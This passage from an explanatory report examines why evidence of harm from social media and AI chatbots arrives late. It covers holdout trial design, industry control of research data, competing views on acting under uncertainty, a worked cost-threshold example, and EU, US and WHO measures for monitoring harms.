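| Response | An independent board receives any alarm within two days. The company returns all users to the old model within two weeks unless the board finds an error in the data. |
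| Publication | All results within 30 days of each analysis, whether or not there is an alarm |

The threshold is 5% divided by the 24 tests (two outcomes, two age bands and six analyses). This keeps the chance of any false statistical alarm over the six months at or below 5%. The plan could reliably detect a constant effect of about 0.09 SD in either age band after one month and about 0.04 SD after six. As in small trials, the estimated effect behind an early alarm will probably be exaggerated, so the company should keep surveying both groups while the board checks the data.

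Like any comparison of two models, the plan can't show whether using a chatbot is harmful in itself. If there is no alarm, the company might keep the two groups separate for longer than six months to look for slower harms. If the volunteers let researchers link their health records, each group of half a million people would provide 250,000 person-years of data in six months. At the usual rate of psychosis, a single test at the end could reliably detect an increase in new cases of about 55%, but not 20%.

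## Who holds the data, and how much evidence should be enough

Only the company that makes a chatbot could run a plan like the one above. It decides who gets which model, keeps the usage records and chooses what to publish. Better study designs will therefore shorten the detection lag only if companies agree to use them or someone requires them to.

Outsiders can work around part of this. The French trial let people choose their own AI tool, and the American deactivation trial used a browser extension. But outsiders cannot keep a random group of users on an older model or look up what a company's past A/B tests found.

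### Control over data and publication

Social media researchers have less access to data than ten years ago. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how most platforms let academics download data automatically in the mid-2010s. Platforms restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. X later told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

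Data that companies do share can be late or incomplete. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data, and had published several papers before anyone discovered that many users were missing from it. In a newer project, run by the Center for Open Science, Meta gives four teams data about teenage users but doesn't let them study which posts those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had studied this and found that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. If harm comes from particular posts, the four teams will have trouble finding it.

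Companies also control what their own scientists publish, as the allegations about Project Mercury illustrate. Pre-registration is only a partial remedy, because a company can analyse its data privately and then invite academics to register a study of the same data. The company can also change the product during a registered study. During the 2020 election studies, which included the Facebook and Instagram deactivation trials, Meta took 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The papers did not mention these measures when they first came out. If the measures made Facebook less upsetting, the Facebook trial understated the benefit of leaving the ordinary version.

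Many academics who study the platforms have ties to the companies. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's rules covered, such as funding or joint work with company staff. Only 20% disclosed such a tie to readers.

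A tie to a company does not prove bias, and papers on mental health were no more likely to have one than papers on other subjects. The clearest difference was that ties were unusually common in research on users who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may be steering academics towards blaming users, or academics may study users because companies release data about them.

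### Orben and Matias's cycle

Orben and Matias argue that these problems reinforce one another. According to the University of Cambridge's account, companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to outside scientists, who lack money and data, so good causal evidence arrives late. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, and companies that expect little regulation have little reason to fund research or share data. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to pay for safety research until there is causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

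Public funding doesn't solve this, because it also tends to arrive late. Orben writes in an April 2025 Nature column, *The fight to keep big tech in check*, that funders pay for such research only once concern about a technology is widespread. By then the public wants answers quickly, but following people long enough to show causation takes years. TikTok reached 17.7 million monthly users in the United Kingdom, 26% of the population, within two years of launching there.

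The cycle plausibly explains why nobody ran a trial on Instagram for ten years, but it explains less about the delay to the Facebook college study, which needed no data from Facebook. Governments also do not always wait for causal evidence. Australia passed its under-16 rule while researchers were still arguing about whether social media harms teenagers.

### Minimum viable evidence

Orben and Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence", in which scientists and governments start testing remedies before anyone has proved the harm. At present, researchers usually have to show that a product causes harm before they are allowed to test a safer design. Under the proposal, research on harms and tests of remedies would run at the same time.

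Testing a remedy can also supply the missing causal evidence. Suppose a chatbot company ends conversations at midnight for a randomly chosen half of its teenage users. If those teenagers sleep better than the others, the company has found a remedy and shown that late-night chatting was harming their sleep. A null result would be less informative, because the teenagers may have switched to another chatbot at midnight.

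Orben and Matias suggest letting panels of affected people or members of the public, or "science courts" of experts who make rapid assessments, decide how much evidence is enough to start a test. Less evidence would be required if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and kept its own safety testing secret. Withholding data would therefore make intervention easier, whereas under the usual rule the company benefits from the resulting lack of proof.

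To decide what to test, they would collect reports of harm from the public and add information about technology to existing records, such as death registers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a related idea from their article, a public list of possible but unconfirmed harms. Items would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in, and scientists could cite it when applying for grants. Such a list might have prompted an earlier experiment on Instagram. But it would favour harms that people can recognise in themselves over those they can't, such as a small rise in loneliness.

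The proposal leaves open what counts as obstruction. A company may have good privacy reasons to withhold teenagers' conversations, and a small company may be unable to afford a trial. A company could also comply by releasing large amounts of data that are useless for estimating effects.

### The case against acting on weak evidence

Andrew Przybylski, Orben's co-author on the 2019 study of adolescents and technology, has been more worried about bad policy. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, argues that rules based on weak or misread findings can do harm. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., but research suggested the law had no effect. China limits minors to three hours of video games a week, and one study found that earlier limits there had not made heavy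 play less common.

The American Academy of Pediatrics once advised no screens before age two and no more than two hours a day after that. It dropped the rule in 2016 after a review found too little evidence for specific limits. Mansfield and colleagues also point out that social media can help some young people, such as gay and transgender teenagers, who would lose that help under a ban. They think age limits push responsibility onto parents when governments should be regulating harmful content.

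These examples are better evidence that such policies fail than that they do harm. But a law that fails still restricts children, and it may lead a government to believe it has dealt with the problem. South Korea took ten years to repeal its law, so one can't assume that a precautionary rule will be temporary.

Most of the examples are also national rules or general advice, introduced without a comparison group. Orben and Matias ask for a lower threshold for testing a remedy, which is a much smaller step than introducing one. Mansfield and colleagues also want more randomised tests of interventions, such as content filters. The two camps agree on the state of the evidence more than one might expect. In a column, Orben describes telling worried parents that researchers could not show that social media was the main driver of children's worsening mental health.

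Przybylski and one of his co-authors were contributing to the Center for Open Science project with Meta when they wrote the paper. They disclosed this and said that the Center had asked for their help, Meta had no power of approval, and nobody had promised them money. Readers may want to know about the connection, but it has no bearing on the South Korean law's effectiveness.

Different starting assumptions can also lead to opposite advice under the same uncertainty. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three American reports on social media and adolescents. The reports relied on similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources. The National Academies found no support for a claim of population-level harm and cautioned against strict age limits. The US Surgeon General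 found too little evidence to call social media safe enough for children and wanted to limit their access further.

The findings of the National Academies and the Surgeon General can both be true, because the first asked whether anyone had proved harm and the second asked whether anyone had proved safety. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments have to act without complete information, but they object to reports that hide how incomplete the information is.

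### How the threshold follows from the costs

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed harm. Suppose a regulator is deciding what to do about a companion chatbot feature that messages teenagers late at night to restart conversations. The losses below are invented and use a single scale that covers everything the regulator cares about, including harm to teenagers and the removal of a feature they enjoy.

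| Decision | Cost if the feature is harmful | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 60 | 0 |
| Test removing it for a random group, then decide | 15 | 2 |
| Remove it for everyone now | 0 | 40 |

Running the test counts as a loss of 2 points. If the feature is harmful, it causes another 13 points of harm during the test. We assume for now that the test always gives the right answer.

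Let p be the probability that the feature is harmful, given the evidence so far. The expected cost of leaving it alone is 60p, and the expected cost of removing it is 40(1 − p). If these are the only two choices, removal is better when:

60p > 40(1 − p), or p > 40 ÷ (40 + 60) = 40%

A regulator who rated a missed harm at 360 instead of 60 would remove the feature if the chance of harm were above 10%. Two people can therefore read the same studies, agree that the chance of harm is 25%, and disagree about whether to remove the feature.

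Testing has an expected loss of 15p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 13p. This is lower than the expected loss from leaving the feature alone when p is above about 4%, and lower than that from removing it immediately when p is below about 72%. Orben and Matias can therefore be right that weak evidence justifies a test, even though Przybylski and his colleagues are right that it does not justify a ban.

The range shrinks if the test is unreliable. If the test misses a real harm half the time, testing is the best choice only between about 9% and 50%. A six-month test of a harm that takes a year to develop could easily be that unreliable.

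If a company refuses to cooperate and the regulator can't run the test without it, the regulator can only remove the feature or leave it alone. In the table, the threshold for removal then falls from 72% to 40%, which supports asking for less evidence when a company obstructs research. But if p is between 4% and 40%, the company benefits from refusing, because leaving the feature alone is then the better of the two remaining choices. To remove that incentive, the regulator would need the power to order a test, or would have to set the threshold below 40% as a deliberate penalty.

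A company's silence can also be evidence of harm. Suppose a regulator initially puts the probability that a feature is harmful at 20%, and companies keep quiet about 80% of harmful features but only 20% of harmless ones. Silence then raises the probability of harm to (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%. But if companies follow legal advice to keep quiet about nearly every feature, the regulator can learn almost nothing from their silence.

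No study can determine how heavily to weigh the losses in the table. It is a question of values how many teenagers must enjoy a feature to outweigh one teenager's depression, which is a good reason to involve the public in setting thresholds.

### What the law makes companies reveal

Four legal measures in Europe and the United States could give outsiders some of the missing information, but none requires a company to create a comparison group.

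| Measure | What companies have to provide | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Internal data, for approved researchers who study serious risks | Results of A/B tests a platform has already run |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents to regulators | Individual deaths or serious damage to health |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Yearly counts of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | How often a chatbot responded to signs of a crisis |
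| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Answers from seven companies about risks to children | What the companies measure and how they respond |

The Digital Services Act is the most useful of these for estimating effects. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Their research must concern "systemic risks", which include serious harm to mental well-being. The European Commission's detailed rules list A/B test results among the data researchers may request, so they could obtain a randomised comparison that the company never published. But they can't make a company run a new test, and an old one that recorded only clicks couldn't be used to measure effects on loneliness.

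The Act was also written with social media and search in mind. It covers a standalone chatbot only if it qualifies as a large platform or search engine and the Commission designates it as one. A right to data also does not guarantee that the data will be good, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that the delays and errors of Social Science One could recur under the Act.

The EU AI Act's fullest monitoring duty applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not to ordinary chatbots. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess major risks and report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The code of practice, a voluntary way of meeting those duties, adds commitments to monitor models after release. It always requires developers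 to consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. A company could follow the code without asking its users about loneliness. Incident reports also have the same weaknesses as voluntary reports of drug side effects.

California's law, signed in October 2025, requires companion-chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies will report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data. Referral counts will be hard to interpret, because a doubling could reflect twice as many users in crisis, twice as many users altogether, or a more sensitive detector.

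In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children before and after release. The answers might uncover another Project Mercury, but the public will see them only if the commission publishes a report. The commission began a similar inquiry into social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

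Courts could go further than any of these measures. In *Social media harm abatement*, Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) see the lawsuits against social media companies as a chance to obtain remedies other than money, including transparent assessments of public health. Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the gap between litigation and science* reports a proposal by Matias and Jonathon Penney that courts use money from rulings and settlements to fund research independent of the industry. A settlement could in principle require a company to run a holdout and let outsiders publish the results. But the results would come late, because people usually sue after they believe the harm has happened.

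### The WHO workshop and a new research coalition

Health experts have begun to ask for monitoring of all chatbots, and not just those sold as mental health products. On 29 January 2026 Delft University of Technology held an online workshop for more than 30 specialists, with support from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), published on 20 March, gives their three recommendations:

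- Governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern.
- Assessments and monitoring of AI should cover mental health, including long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.
- Developers of AI tools for mental health support should design them with mental health experts and people who have experienced mental illness, including the young.

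The monitoring recommendation would fill a gap in the EU code but does not specify a comparison group. One participant called for independent investment to test the effects. These are workshop conclusions, so they do not bind governments or companies.

In October 2026 a new organisation, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, announced a longer list of research priorities after a two-day meeting at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (*Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), attendees agreed on seven areas for urgent research: mental illness, thinking and learning, relationships, emotions and identity, dependency, how people form beliefs, and child development. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep updating. The infrastructure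 could save time if it let researchers recruit study participants before the next major release.

The coalition has close ties to campaign groups. Fairplay (2026), which campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced in February that it was joining the launch alongside the university, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. Fairplay was already working to pass laws on children and AI, and it said in the announcement that chatbots and AI toys had caused serious harm. The coalition was then called the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition. In its literature review, the coalition describes the project as an effort to bridge research and advocacy, and its plans include public relations support for research teams and policy groups.

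Campaigners can be useful to research because they hear from affected families early and have no reason to protect a company's profits. But a group seeking a law also has a stake in the results, since it has a reason to prefer studies that find harm. The coalition also collects anonymous accounts from adults who noticed changes in themselves or others after long use of AI, and people whose use went well are less likely to send one in. Its researchers could deal with much of this by disclosing their ties to campaign groups, registering their analyses in advance and publishing results that show no harm.
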